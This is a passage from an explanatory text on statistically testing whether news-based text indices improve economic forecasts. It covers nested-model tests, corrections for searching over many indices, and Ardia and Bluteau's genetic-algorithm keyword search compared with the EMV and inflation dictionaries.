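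Zhu and Timmermann recommend a simpler calculation for rolling forecasts. The forecaster divides the loss differences into a few consecutive blocks, averages each block, and runs a t-test on the averages. The version with two blocks was reliable in the strongly skewed case above, where it rejected 7.2% of the time. But a two-sided test at the 5% level then needs a t-statistic of about 12.7, so a gain passes only if it is nearly the same size in both halves of the sample. Using more blocks lowers this threshold but makes neighbouring averages more dependent on each other.

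Econometricians have also looked for tests that keep the Diebold-Mariano form but avoid the zero variance. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the statistic, and its method works under different estimation schemes and loss functions. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) builds on the encompassing idea behind ENC-t and avoids the zero variance without discarding any forecasts.

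## Testing an index whose words were chosen by search

The tests above treat the text index as given, but forecasters often choose a tuned index after trying many versions, so some of its apparent skill may come from the search itself. The tuned index also has to beat both the model without text and the dictionary it is meant to replace.

### Three comparisons

Call the dictionary index D(t) and the tuned index T(t). A full evaluation needs four regressions with the same controls, estimation scheme and forecast dates:

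| Model | Regression |
|---|---|
| No text | y(t+h) = α + γ·z(t) + ε(t+h) |
| Dictionary | y(t+h) = α + δ·D(t) + γ·z(t) + ε(t+h) |
| Tuned | y(t+h) = α + β·T(t) + γ·z(t) + ε(t+h) |
| Both | y(t+h) = α + δ·D(t) + β·T(t) + γ·z(t) + ε(t+h) |

To test whether the tuned index beats no index, the forecaster compares Tuned with No text. The models are nested and the null hypothesis is β = 0, so the Clark-West test is suitable. A rejection means that the news contains information about the target, although a list of six keywords might have extracted the same information.

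Testing whether the tuned index beats the dictionary means comparing two models, Tuned and Dictionary, neither of which is a special case of the other. Their forecasts differ even at the true coefficients, so the loss difference has a positive variance and the Diebold-Mariano test works as intended. The test should be two-sided, because the dictionary may win. If neither index has any predictive content, however, both models reduce to No text, and the loss difference at the true coefficients has zero variance. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht's test for overlapping models covers this case. It makes sense to compare each index with No text first, because ranking the two is of little use if neither improves the forecast.

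The forecaster compares Both with Dictionary to test whether the tuned index adds anything to the dictionary. The models are nested again, so the Clark-West test applies, with the dictionary model as the benchmark and β = 0 as the null hypothesis. Comparing Both with Tuned shows whether the dictionary adds anything to the tuned index.

If the search selects the word "uncertainty", the tuned index may easily beat a forecast that uses no text but add nothing to a dictionary that already counts that word. A tuned index can also be less accurate than the dictionary and still improve a forecast that already uses the dictionary.

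### Forecast encompassing

The idea of encompassing explains how a worse forecast can be useful. Let e1 be the dictionary model's error and e2 the tuned model's. If the forecaster gives the tuned forecast a weight λ and the dictionary forecast the remaining 1 − λ, the blend's error is e1 − λ·(e1 − e2). The weight that minimises its mean squared error is

λ = E[e1·(e1 − e2)] / E[(e1 − e2)²]

As before, the dictionary forecast encompasses the tuned one if this weight is zero, which happens when E[e1·(e1 − e2)] = 0.

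Suppose the dictionary model has an MSPE of 1.00, the tuned model has 1.04, and the product of their errors averages 0.96. The best weight on the tuned forecast is then (1.00 − 0.96) / (1.00 + 1.04 − 2 × 0.96) = 0.04 / 0.12, or one third. The blend's MSPE is about 0.987, lower than either model's, because the two models make partly different errors, which offset each other when the forecasts are averaged. No forecaster could have achieved exactly 0.987, since the weight is calculated from the same errors it is meant to reduce, but the lower error is a reason to estimate the model with both indices.

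The forecaster can test this for two rival forecasts by regressing e1 on e1 − e2 without a constant. The slope estimates λ, and its standard error should allow for overlapping forecasts. A slope near zero favours the dictionary alone, a slope near one favours the tuned index alone, and a slope clearly between them favours using both.

For nested models, the Clark-West test checks this same condition. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* points out that, with the true coefficients, the best weight on the larger model is zero if its extra predictors are useless and one if they have predictive power. Intermediate weights, like the one third in the earlier Clark-West example, come from errors in estimating the coefficients.

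### When the index is itself an estimate

Clark and West's theory assumes least-squares estimation and a small, fixed set of extra predictors that the forecaster observes directly. How far a tuned index departs from these assumptions depends on how the forecaster uses it in the evaluation period.

The simplest method is to freeze the index. If the forecaster chooses the words using data up to December 2012 and never changes them, T(t) is from then on an ordinary series computed by a fixed rule, like a dictionary index. The search still makes the forecasts worse, because some of the chosen words matched the target by coincidence. The estimated β is therefore too large, and the forecasts after 2012 move too much. This raises the tuned model's MSPE but should not produce many false rejections, because, as before, if the index is useless, the product of the benchmark's error e1 and the revision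 f2 − f1 averages about zero, however badly the forecaster chose the revision.

Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, simulated unpredictable exchange-rate returns and forecast them with ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The predictors were 30 past returns with their powers and pairwise products, more than 500 in all. At a nominal 10% level, a Clark-West-type statistic rejected the true null hypothesis between 10.0% and 12.4% of the time. However, the benchmark was a forecast of zero, so the result doesn't directly cover regressions with controls. The result also requires a method that never sets every coefficient to zero, because the two forecasts would be identical if it did.

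A forecaster can instead re-tune the index at every forecast date, repeating the search with the data available then. The index then has no single history, since the forecast made in March 2015 may use a different value for June 1998 than the forecast made in February, because the words have changed. There is also no single coefficient β to test, so the natural null hypothesis is that nothing the search can build from the news helps predict the target beyond the controls. The argument about the product of e1 and the revision still applies, but there is no general proof that the tests' normal distribution holds for keywords chosen this way. The Giacomini-White approach is an alternative, since the procedure it tests can include the search.

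The theory fits worst when a machine-learning model is fed thousands of word counts. Escanciano and Parra give two conditions under which ordinary standard errors remain valid for such a model's out-of-sample loss. The first holds when the forecaster fits and scores the model with the same measure of loss, such as squared error. Fitting by squared error and scoring by absolute error generally violates this condition. The second is that the estimated coefficients approach their true values quickly as the sample grows. For the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, this requires that only a few predictors matter and that the predictors are not near-copies of one another.

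Their simulations show what happens otherwise. With as many predictors as observations, they checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the MSPE of the model with its true coefficients:

| Simulated data, 6,000 observations | P equal to R | P a quarter of R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 relevant predictors | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| About 50 relevant predictors | 0.2% | 37.4% |
| 15 relevant predictors, all predictors nearly identical | 0.4% | 16.8% |

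News probably resembles the two lower rows more than the top one, because many words each carry a little information and words such as "prices" and "inflation" rise and fall together. The intervals miss because estimation error raises the measured loss. A machine-learning model can therefore fail to beat a benchmark even when the words contain information.

### Tests for factors and large pools of predictors

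Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, avoids the zero variance of nested comparisons by computing the two models' MSPEs over slightly different periods. With 100 forecasts, the benchmark's MSPE might cover all 100 and the larger model's only the first 90. Even if the models are identical, the two averages differ by chance, and the scaled difference follows a normal distribution in large samples. The method also allows for persistent predictors, which drift for years without returning to their average, as some news indices do. Pitarakis shows that the test is most powerful when the two periods are nearly equal. The forecaster chooses the cut-off, so it should be fixed in advance like any other setting.

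Pitarakis's later encompassing test uses every forecast. It estimates one of the averages as the midpoint between the averages of two sub-periods of unequal length, for instance the first 40 forecasts and the last 60. This gives the earlier forecasts slightly more weight than a plain average would, which keeps the variance positive.

These proofs assume that the forecaster observes the predictors. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, extended them to factors re-estimated at every forecast date. A factor is a common movement extracted from many series, which for text could be hundreds of word counts or topic shares. They prove that the test statistics remain normally distributed if enough of the underlying series respond to the factors. They also noticed that Pitarakis's simulations had estimated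 the factors only once, using the whole sample, which lets later data influence early forecasts.

Morico and Stauskas (2025), in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, did the same for factors computed as averages of groups of series, such as all price series or all labour-market series. The average count of words about jobs would be a similar factor for text. Their tests still work if the forecaster includes too many factors or if the links between the series and the factors change abruptly.

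None of this covers a fully tuned index. In the theory, the forecaster extracts factors without looking at the target, whereas a search picks words because they fit the target. The theory therefore applies better to a topic model, or to a learned index trained on human labels, than to keywords selected to predict inflation.

Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023), in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*, tackle the related problem of a pool that may contain more predictors than observations. They compare a forecast of the target's past average with a regression on one candidate, repeat this for every candidate, and average the test statistics. If no candidate has predictive power, all the statistics are the same in large samples, so their average is also normal, whatever the correlations between candidates. If the test rejects, a second step picks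 the candidate that improves the forecast most, which was new orders in manufacturing in their application to US economic activity. For text, the test could show whether any of several hundred word counts is useful, but only against the past average. By the earlier argument about benchmarks, beating that average would not show that the words add anything to published statistics.

### How many tries

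If a forecaster tests 20 useless indices at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. With five tries it is 23%. Indices from the same newspapers are correlated, so the true figure is usually lower, but it stays above 5%. If the forecaster reports only the best of 20 independent tests, its t-statistic has to exceed about 2.80, instead of 1.645, to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

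A researcher working with text can easily try twenty measures. In *Which Text Matters*, Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026) related 45 measures of the language in 224 European Central Bank press conferences, including several for tone alone, to professional forecasters' inflation expectations. Their Bayesian method gave each measure a probability of belonging in the model. Among five measures of tone and policy stance, it kept a score designed for the central bank's statements and a general-purpose sentiment word list. It excluded the standard finance dictionary and FinBERT, a language model that rates sentiment in financial text. The researchers conclude that if they had picked one measure in advance, their findings would have depended heavily on which one. The study explains expectations within the sample rather than forecasting them, but a forecaster has the same measures to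 choose from.

Correcting for a search requires knowing how many versions the forecaster tried. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) argues that in modern machine learning this number is often hidden or effectively infinite, because each trial depends on the results of earlier ones. The genetic keyword search in the next section has this problem. Forecasters can avoid it by searching only on data that the final test doesn't use. An algorithm may compare 100,000 keyword combinations on the training data, but if only one is then run on the test period, the test counts as a single try.

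An out-of-sample test of such an index is valid only if every step of the search uses only the training data. Gogas (2026) shows how easily a test can go wrong in *4Cast Lab*, a paper describing a free forecasting program. Using 80 observations and 120 predictors of pure noise, Gogas first selected predictors, the step that corresponds to choosing an index's words, from all 80 observations. Gogas then split the same observations to check the model, which scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. When the selection was repeated within each split, without the held-out observations, the score was 0.42.

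### Reality checks and model confidence sets

If only a few indices reach the test period, the Holm procedure is enough. It ranks the p-values of the m tests and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

For larger sets, Halbert White's Reality Check tests whether *any* index beats the benchmark. The forecaster:

1. Computes each index's average gain in squared error over the benchmark and notes the largest.
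2. Draws blocks of consecutive months at random to make an artificial test period, using the same months for every index.
3. Recomputes the average gains, subtracts each index's original average, and notes the largest again.
4. Repeats this about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that exceed the real one.

Using the same months for every index preserves the correlation between indices, so 20 near-identical indices are penalised much less than 20 unrelated ones. As *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) explains, the Reality Check takes its critical value from the least favourable case. Step 3 therefore treats every index as exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding very poor indices makes a good one harder to detect. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA) reduces this problem by dividing each gain by its standard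 error and limiting the influence of indices that did clearly worse than the benchmark.

Gogas compared these rules on simulated data with 300 months, five predictors and a 60-month test period. The program fitted ten models to each of 100 samples per design. In two designs the target was a random walk, which no model can forecast better than by its last value, so every success was false. The weak and strong signals explained 5% and 30% of the variance of the target's monthly change. The table shows how often each rule declared a success:

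| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test period has a lower RMSE | 32% | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Model chosen on training data has a lower RMSE | 25% | 21% | 41% | 81% |
| Same model, Diebold-Mariano test at 5% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Same model, Clark-West test at 5% | 7% | 13% | 23% | 85% |
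| Reality Check over all ten | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPA test over all ten | 1% | 5% | 9% | 43% |

Picking the best performer on the test period gave a false success in about a third of the random-walk samples. The Reality Check avoided false successes but never detected the real signals. The Clark-West test was the most powerful, but it rejected the null too often when the predictors were random walks. Forecasters who combine a drifting news index with a target in levels, such as the unemployment rate, face the same risk, which is a reason to forecast the change in the target instead.

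The Reality Check and SPA tests use raw gains, so they don't allow for the estimation noise in models that nest the benchmark. Two methods deal with this. *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets* applies the Clark-West adjustment to each model's gain and tests the largest t-statistic. In its simulations, this test had the most power of the methods compared, including the Reality Check. *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2012) develops a bootstrap for many models that all nest the same benchmark.

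A *model confidence set* compares models without a benchmark. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects, it removes the worst model and tests again, stopping when the test no longer rejects. At the 90% level, the set should contain the best model in about 90% of samples. A large set means that the data contain little information about which model is best. Gogas applied the procedure to ten models of the US unemployment rate, tested on forecasts from 2010 to 2025, and all ten remained in the set at every horizon. A tree-based model had beaten the random walk by 19% at 12 months, but the SPA test gave a p-value of 0.12 at that horizon, so the gain was not significant after allowing for the search over ten models.

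### Choosing the sample split after seeing the results

Searching over start dates for the test period also produces false successes, even with a single index. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect for a model with one more coefficient than its benchmark. A forecaster who tries every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the smallest p-value rejects a true null hypothesis 15% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Trying only splits between 80% and 90% still gives a rate above 10%. False successes tend to come from short test periods late in the sample, whereas real predictability tends to show up most strongly when the test period starts early.

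Their remedy is to treat the smallest p-value as a test statistic with a stricter threshold, about 1% or lower, to keep the true error rate at 5%. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, found a similar problem with the length of the estimation window and proposed tests that evaluate forecasts over a wide range of lengths.

Researchers give conflicting advice on where to split the sample between estimation and testing. Hansen and Timmermann find that power is highest with a long test period, while Escanciano and Parra recommend a test period that is short relative to the estimation sample. Their advice differs because the models differ. A regression with one text index needs little data to estimate, so the forecaster can start testing early, but a model with thousands of word counts needs most of the sample for training, so its test will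 have less power.

In a blog post on these results, Diebold, co-author of the Diebold-Mariano test, largely agreed with Inoue and Kilian that comparing nested models out of sample loses power for no benefit, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann study. This objection is strong for a fixed dictionary but much weaker for a tuned index, because a full-sample t-test on words chosen from the same sample will usually look significant even if the words are useless. Held-out data are the simplest protection against this, though using them means accepting the loss of power.

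### A protocol for comparing a tuned index with a dictionary

Suppose a forecaster has monthly data from January 1990 to December 2024 and wants to forecast inflation three months ahead.

1. **Fix the design.** Before looking at any results, write down the target, horizon, controls, dictionary, significance level and sample split. For example, use 1990–2004 for training, 2005–2012 for validation and 2013–2024 for the test, which leaves 144 test forecasts. Assign each forecast to a period by the date it predicts, as Chi and colleagues do. They used forecasts for dates up to December 1999 to choose their models' settings, and later ones up to December 2024 to test them.
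2. **Search for words on the training data.** Any number of keyword lists, weights or language models is allowed at this stage.
3. **Choose the settings on the validation period.** These include the number of keywords, the strength of shrinkage and the smoothing of the index. Move through the period month by month and repeat the word search at each date with the data available then.
4. **Respect the horizon.** The forecast for January 2013 dates from October 2012, so the latest training example pairs July's index with October's inflation. Gogas calls removing the later pairs a purge. If October's figure is not yet out, the last usable pair is a month earlier.
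5. **Settle on one tuned index.** Either freeze its words or fix the rule for re-tuning it during the test period.
6. **Run the test period once.** Produce forecasts from No text, Dictionary, Tuned and Both, and report each model's RMSE relative to No text.
7. **Make the three comparisons.** Use the Clark-West test for Tuned against No text and for Both against Dictionary, and the Diebold-Mariano test for Tuned against Dictionary. Adjust the p-values with the Holm procedure, counting every horizon and target. If several tuned indices reached this stage, use one of the multiple-model tests above.
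8. **Plot the cumulative difference in squared errors** for each comparison.

The plot in the last step shows when the gain occurred. For each month of the test period it gives

G(t) = sum of (e1² − e2²) from the first test month to month t

where e1 is the benchmark's error. The line rises when the text model is more accurate and falls when it is less accurate. Its final height divided by the number of forecasts is the difference in MSPE. The plot uses raw squared errors, without the Clark-West adjustment.

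Suppose the line ends at 7.2 after 144 forecasts, an average gain of 0.05 on a benchmark MSPE of 1.00. If it rose by 6.0 between April and June 2020, the other 141 months contributed only 1.2, or less than 0.01 each. The index may have been useful in the pandemic but nearly useless otherwise, and one episode is little evidence about the next crisis. Gogas's unemployment forecasts had the same weakness, because the jump from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020 dominated every model's errors.

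With recursive estimation, the same plot also shows whether the tuned index forecasts better from most starting dates or only from the one the forecaster reported. Starting the test period later leaves the remaining forecasts unchanged, so the gain from any later starting month is the line's final height minus its height just before that month.

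## An experiment in searching for the best keywords

Ardia and Bluteau used an algorithm to search for the keyword rule whose index best follows a chosen series, and ran it on 763,542 *Wall Street Journal* articles. Forecasters should confine this kind of search to the training data. In months held back for testing, the rules it found tracked expected stock-market volatility and household inflation expectations much more closely than keyword lists from earlier research did. This does not establish that such rules improve forecasts, because each index and its target come from the same month.

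### A keyword rule as a grid of zeros and ones

The method rests on the selection matrix, a grid with a row for each word in the vocabulary and a column for each condition an article has to meet. A 1 means that the word satisfies the condition. An article passes if, for every column, it contains at least one of the words marked 1. The EPU rule has three columns, or dimensions:

| Word | Economy | Uncertainty | Policy |
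|---|---|---|---|
| economic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| economy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| uncertain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Congress | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| deficit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Federal Reserve | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| legislation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| regulation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White House | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| every other word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In symbols, let a(w) be 1 if the article contains word w and 0 if not, and let S(w,k) be the entry for word w in column k. The article passes if

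a(1)·S(1,k) + a(2)·S(2,k) + … ≥ 1 for every column k

The invented article about furniture makers contained "economy", "uncertainty" and "Congress", so its three sums are 1, 1 and 1. If "lawmakers" replaced "Congress", the sums would be 1, 1 and 0, and the article would fail.

A rule counts an article if it contains at least one word from every column of the grid. A grid with one column is therefore a plain list, and any word on it is enough. The simplest rule, which counts articles containing "inflation", is a grid with one column and a single 1. Once a forecaster has written several rules in this form, a computer can compare, alter and combine them.

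A grid does not account for how often a word appears or what surrounds it, so it counts "uncertainty has faded" the same as "uncertainty has grown". It also gives every article that passes the same weight.

### How the search scores a grid

To score a grid S, the computer finds the articles that pass, turns them into a monthly series x(t), and measures how well the series fits the target. The search picks S, α and β to make the errors small in the earlier regression of y(t+h) on x(t), here without controls. The horizon h is zero for an index that moves with the target in the same month and positive for one that predicts it.

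Ardia and Bluteau add penalties to the objective to limit overfitting. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 0.5 per word and a list of six words has a training error of 50.0. If adding a seventh word lowers the error to 49.7, the penalised score rises from 53.0 to 53.2, so the search rejects the word. With a penalty of 0.1 per word, the search would accept it.

There are too many possible grids to score them all. Even with only 100 candidate words and three columns, the 300 cells can be filled in 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, ways. The score also jumps when a word enters or leaves the list, so standard gradient-based optimisers don't work.

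### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm deals with such problems by keeping many candidate solutions at once and breeding new ones from the best. Applied to keywords, it works as follows:

1. **Population.** The algorithm starts with a collection of grids and scores each on the training data.
2. **Crossover.** It picks pairs of grids, favouring those with good scores, and combines each pair into new ones. If one parent has a good set of uncertainty words and the other a good set of policy words, a child may inherit both.
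3. **Mutation.** It makes small random changes to some of the children, which brings in words that neither parent had.
4. **Replacement.** It scores the children, lets them take the place of weaker grids, and returns to step 2 until the scores stop improving or a set number of rounds has passed.

Ardia and Bluteau wrote their own crossover and mutation operations for keyword grids because the standard versions suit this problem badly. The standard mutation flips random cells between 0 and 1. In a grid of 3,000 cells with ten 1s, a random flip adds a word 99.7% of the time, so the lists would keep growing. The standard crossover cuts both parents at a random point and joins the pieces, which can easily leave a child with an empty column, and a grid with an empty column selects no articles.

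Their algorithm uses three mutation operations instead of one. It can add a word to a keyword list, remove a word, or do both at once, by swapping one word for another or moving a word to a different column. Because these operations are separate, the search can shorten a list as readily as lengthen it.

They also narrow the vocabulary with embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Cutting 1,000 candidate words to 100 would reduce a three-column grid from 3,000 cells to 300. Narrowing also removes many words related to the target only by chance, though the results show that some remain.

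Two further steps guard against overfitting. The researchers first validate candidate rules on months that the search did not use. They then prune the list the search produced, because a useless word can survive many rounds by being in the same grid as useful ones.

### Recovering the EPU keywords

Before using the algorithm on economic data, Ardia and Bluteau tested whether it could recover the known keywords of the EPU rule from the index. With three dimensions, it found them exactly.

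The same test with one dimension gave a clear case of overfitting:

| One-dimensional search | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Looser fit | 49.94 | 51.73 |
| Closer fit | 46.67 | 57.61 |

The training error fell by 6.5% and the test error rose by 11%, which widened the gap between them from about 2 points to about 11.

The search failed because a single list cannot require an article to mention the economy, uncertainty and policy together. If "economy" is on the list, every article containing the word passes, including those with no connection to policy. The search can only look for words whose frequency happens to rise and fall with the index, and a longer search finds more words that match only in the training years. More training data would make these false matches harder to find, but a single list still could not express the EPU rule.

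The exact recovery shows that the search can find the right answer among a vast number of wrong ones, provided that a grid of the right shape can express it. There was a true list to recover because the EPU index is produced by a keyword rule. A real target such as inflation expectations has no such list, and the forecaster doesn't know how many columns to allow. The one-dimensional result shows the harm a wrong guess can do, and that data outside the training sample can expose the mistake.

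### The Equity Market Volatility index

The first real target is the VIX, and the rival keyword list comes from the Equity Market Volatility (EMV) index. In *Policy News and Stock Market Volatility*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2019) built this index in much the same way as the EPU index, but chose the words differently. The EPU project needed students to read articles because economic policy uncertainty has no official measure. For stock-market volatility, the researchers could use an official measure, the VIX, to choose the words.

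They fixed the economy terms ("economic", "economy" and "financial") and wrote short lists of candidates for the other two columns. Five candidates related to the stock market and six to volatility, which makes 2⁵ × 2⁶ = 2,048 combinations. For each combination they built an index from a 30% sample of relevant articles in four newspapers, regressed the VIX on it with monthly data from 1990 to 2015, and kept the combination with the highest R². The winner was:

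- stock market: "stock market", "equity", "equities" and "Standard and Poor's" with its variants
- volatility: "volatile", "volatility", "uncertain", "uncertainty", "risk" and "risky"

The search dropped "VIX" itself. It also dropped "S&P" but kept "Standard and Poor's", which no economist choosing words by their meaning would do.

EMV is therefore a tuned index when the target is the VIX, although people wrote its short list of candidate terms. Baker and colleagues left out terms such as "Lehman Brothers", "Bernanke" and "Iraq war", which might have improved the fit to past data but failed on new data. For the VIX, Ardia and Bluteau's experiment compares a wide search with a narrow one, both guided by the VIX.

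The narrow search has held up well. The researchers settled on the words in 2018 and have not changed them since. In monthly regressions of the VIX on the index, R² was 0.61 for 1985–2018 and 0.56 for 2019–2023, a period that includes the pandemic. The slope changed little, from 0.75 to 0.71. They estimated the second regression on the same 60 months it describes, so it tests whether the words still track the VIX but does not test forecasts.

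They also compared EMV with NVIX, Manela and Moreira's tuned index. From January 1985 to March 2016, the correlation with the VIX was 0.78 for EMV and 0.70 for NVIX. For earlier periods, they compared both indices with the realised volatility of stock returns. The correlation was 0.46 for EMV and −0.02 for NVIX in 1960–1984, but nearly equal in 1928–1959, at 0.55 for EMV and 0.56 for NVIX.

The two indices use different texts as well as different methods. EMV uses the full text of eleven newspapers, while NVIX uses only headlines and abstracts from the front page of one. When Baker and colleagues computed EMV from a single newspaper over 1985–2023, R² fell from 0.61 to between 0.23 (*Dallas Morning News*) and 0.47 (*Washington Post*), with 0.35 for the *Wall Street Journal*. NVIX, which uses the *Journal*'s front pages, reached 0.48 over its shorter period. The fixed keywords' lead over NVIX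 appears to come from the extra newspapers, since NVIX has the higher R² when both indices use only the *Journal*.

EMV and NVIX each add explanatory power to the other. A regression on both had an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for EMV alone and 0.48 for NVIX alone, and both coefficients were significant. This regression is an in-sample version of the Both model, one of the four described earlier.

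### One word for inflation

The competing index for household inflation expectations is much simpler. In *The Demand and Supply of Information about Inflation*, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2022) calculated the monthly share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines that contained the stem "inflat". From 2004 to early 2022, this share had a correlation of 0.68 with US consumer price inflation. A similar series based on Google searches for "inflation" had a correlation of 0.74.

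They designed the measure to represent the supply of information about inflation and used Google searches to represent the demand. They tuned neither to household expectations. Both series had substantial and significant power to explain inflation expectations. Google searches mattered more than the *Journal* in explaining consumer and business surveys, while the *Journal* mattered more in explaining professional forecasters' expectations. Marcellino and Stevanovic suggest the difference arises because not everyone reads the newspaper.

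The one-word index is still likely to be easier to beat than EMV, because it uses a single term and nobody fitted it to the target.

### Results on the test window

Ardia and Bluteau report root mean squared errors multiplied by 100:

| Target, same month | Dictionary index | Tuned index | Reduction in RMSE | Reduction in MSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIX | 72.78 | 46.14 | 37% | 60% |
| Household inflation expectations | 87.73 | 66.16 | 25% | 43% |

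The errors are measured on a rescaled target. An RMSE of 0.46 cannot be in VIX points, because even EMV, which tracks the VIX closely, is off by 2.5 points in an average month. If one unit is a standard deviation of the VIX (7.8 points over 1985–2016), the RMSE is about 3.6 points for the tuned index and about 5.7 for the dictionary index.

These differences are large, and they come from months that the search did not use. A rule that had only memorised the training data would have had a low training error and a high test error, like the one-column grid in the recovery test. The VIX result is more impressive because the search beat keywords that other researchers had already fitted to the same target.

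Part of the gain may come from the choice of newspaper. The EMV keywords were chosen using four regional papers, not the *Wall Street Journal*. A financial newspaper uses words like "risk" and "equity" on quiet days too, so a rule that works for papers in Dallas or Miami may select too many routine articles from the *Journal*. Tuning the keywords on the *Journal*'s own articles can adapt them to its vocabulary, but that advantage may not carry over to other newspapers.

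Adding newspapers is another way to improve an index. In Baker and colleagues' regressions, using all eleven papers instead of the *Journal* alone raised R² from 0.35 to 0.61 with the same keywords, which corresponds to an RMSE about 23% lower. This result is in-sample and comes from a different period, so it is not strictly comparable with the 37% from tuning. It does suggest that a forecaster with access to several archives could get a good part of the improvement by averaging across them. An experiment on one newspaper cannot show whether tuning still helps once the index covers eleven.

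### Odd words on the list

The tuned rules contain some words an economist would not have chosen, such as "club" and "hardware", which have no obvious connection with market volatility or consumer prices.

The search could have selected such words for a good reason. In a grid with several columns, a word only has to help separate useful articles from useless ones among those that satisfy the other columns, and doesn't have to describe the target. An ordinary word can do that if it is common in one section of the newspaper or one type of report. "Hardware", for instance, might bring in articles about technology companies, whose shares are volatile.

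Some of the keywords the search finds are likely to correlate with the target by chance. If 2,000 words have no relation to the target and the training sample has 120 months, each word's correlation with the target has a standard error of about 0.09, and on average about two of the words will have a correlation above 0.3 in absolute value. News coverage and the VIX both drift for months at a time, which makes chance correlations larger and more common than this calculation implies. Embeddings, validation and pruning reduce the problem but do not remove it.

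The test window shows that the list as a whole tracked the target in new data, but not that every word helped, since a list with eight good words and two accidental ones can still do well. A forecaster could check a suspicious word by deleting it and measuring the test error again, although doing this for many words turns the test window into another training set. The forecaster could also repeat the search with different random starting populations. A word that appears in nearly every run is more likely to carry information than one that appears once.

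Odd words also make an index harder to interpret and to reproduce in other languages. When EMV rises, a user can read the articles and see that they concern volatile markets. If an index rises because more articles mention clubs, the user can't tell whether the economy or the newspaper has changed. Baker and colleagues preferred words such as "stock market" and "uncertainty" partly because they translate easily, and "Standard and Poor's" has a counterpart in any country with a national share index. It is hard to choose a German counterpart for a word whose role in English is unclear.

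### From tracking a series to forecasting it

Both results in the 2024 working paper are same-month relations. Traders can see the VIX throughout the day, so an index that reproduces this month's VIX from this month's newspapers gives a forecaster no new information. It can be useful for other purposes, such as estimating volatility in decades before the VIX existed or identifying which news accompanies volatility. The case for the index is better for household expectations, because surveys appear monthly and newspapers daily, but such a nowcast would still need testing with the data available on each date.

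An index that tracks a variable well can be a poor predictor once the forecast includes the variable's own past values. In Baker and colleagues' regressions, EMV values from two earlier months were significant in explaining the VIX when the only other variable was the current month's EMV. These earlier values lost most of their significance after the researchers added the previous month's VIX, which had a coefficient of 0.67. The earlier EMV values had mostly been a substitute for information in the previous month's VIX.

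The working paper's tables have no row with β held at zero, so they do not show how far either index improves on a forecast without text, and the scale of the errors gives only a rough idea. If the VIX had a variance of one during the test window, always predicting its average would give an error of 100. The dictionary index would explain about 47% of the variance and the tuned index about 79%. For inflation expectations the shares would be about 23% and 56%. But if the window was calm and the standard deviation of the VIX was 0.6, predicting the average would give an error of 60, which is lower than the dictionary index's, and the tuned index would improve on it by 23% instead of 54%. A forecast based on last month's value would be even harder to improve on. Marcellino and Stevanovic control for the previous period's expectation in their own regressions of expectations on news, using the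 current news index in one version and last period's in the other.

The experiment also has no significance test. Two or three months may account for much of the difference in squared error, because the VIX stays near its average most of the time and jumps in crises. The gains of 37% and 25% could therefore be luck, despite their size. A Diebold-Mariano test of the tuned index against the dictionary would take this into account, and a plot of the cumulative difference would show whether a few months produce most of the gain. The other two comparisons that a tuned index needs call for tests for nested models.

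A smaller problem is that Ardia and Bluteau built the vocabulary from the whole sample, including the test years. A forecaster at the start of the test window could not have known which words would be common later. The effect is probably minor, because the search chose among those words using earlier data, and a word that first became common in the test years would have been of little use in training. The researchers could easily fix this by rebuilding the vocabulary from the training articles alone.

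### The published version

In the *International Journal of Forecasting* version (2026), Ardia and Bluteau move from tracking to forecasting, tuning indices to predict inflation at various horizons, again with *Wall Street Journal* articles. This bears much more directly on whether tuned keywords improve forecasts, and inflation several months ahead is a harder target than the current VIX.

The journal's abstract gives no accuracy figures, and the full article is open only to subscribers. Ardia and Bluteau described their indices as superior to existing ones in the 2024 abstract, but in the 2026 abstract they describe only the method and the application, not how the forecasts compared.

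In the published version, Ardia and Bluteau cite the Diebold-Mariano test and Clark and McCracken's 2001 paper on equal accuracy and encompassing in nested models, neither of which they cited in the working paper. This suggests that the published version evaluates the indices differently and fills the main gap in the earlier one, but the citations don't show which model forecast better, by how much, or at which horizons. Until those results are more widely available, the public results from this experiment are strong evidence that a search can find keywords that follow a series in unseen months, but they don't show whether those keywords predict it.

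## Dictionaries and learned indices in forecasts of output and employment

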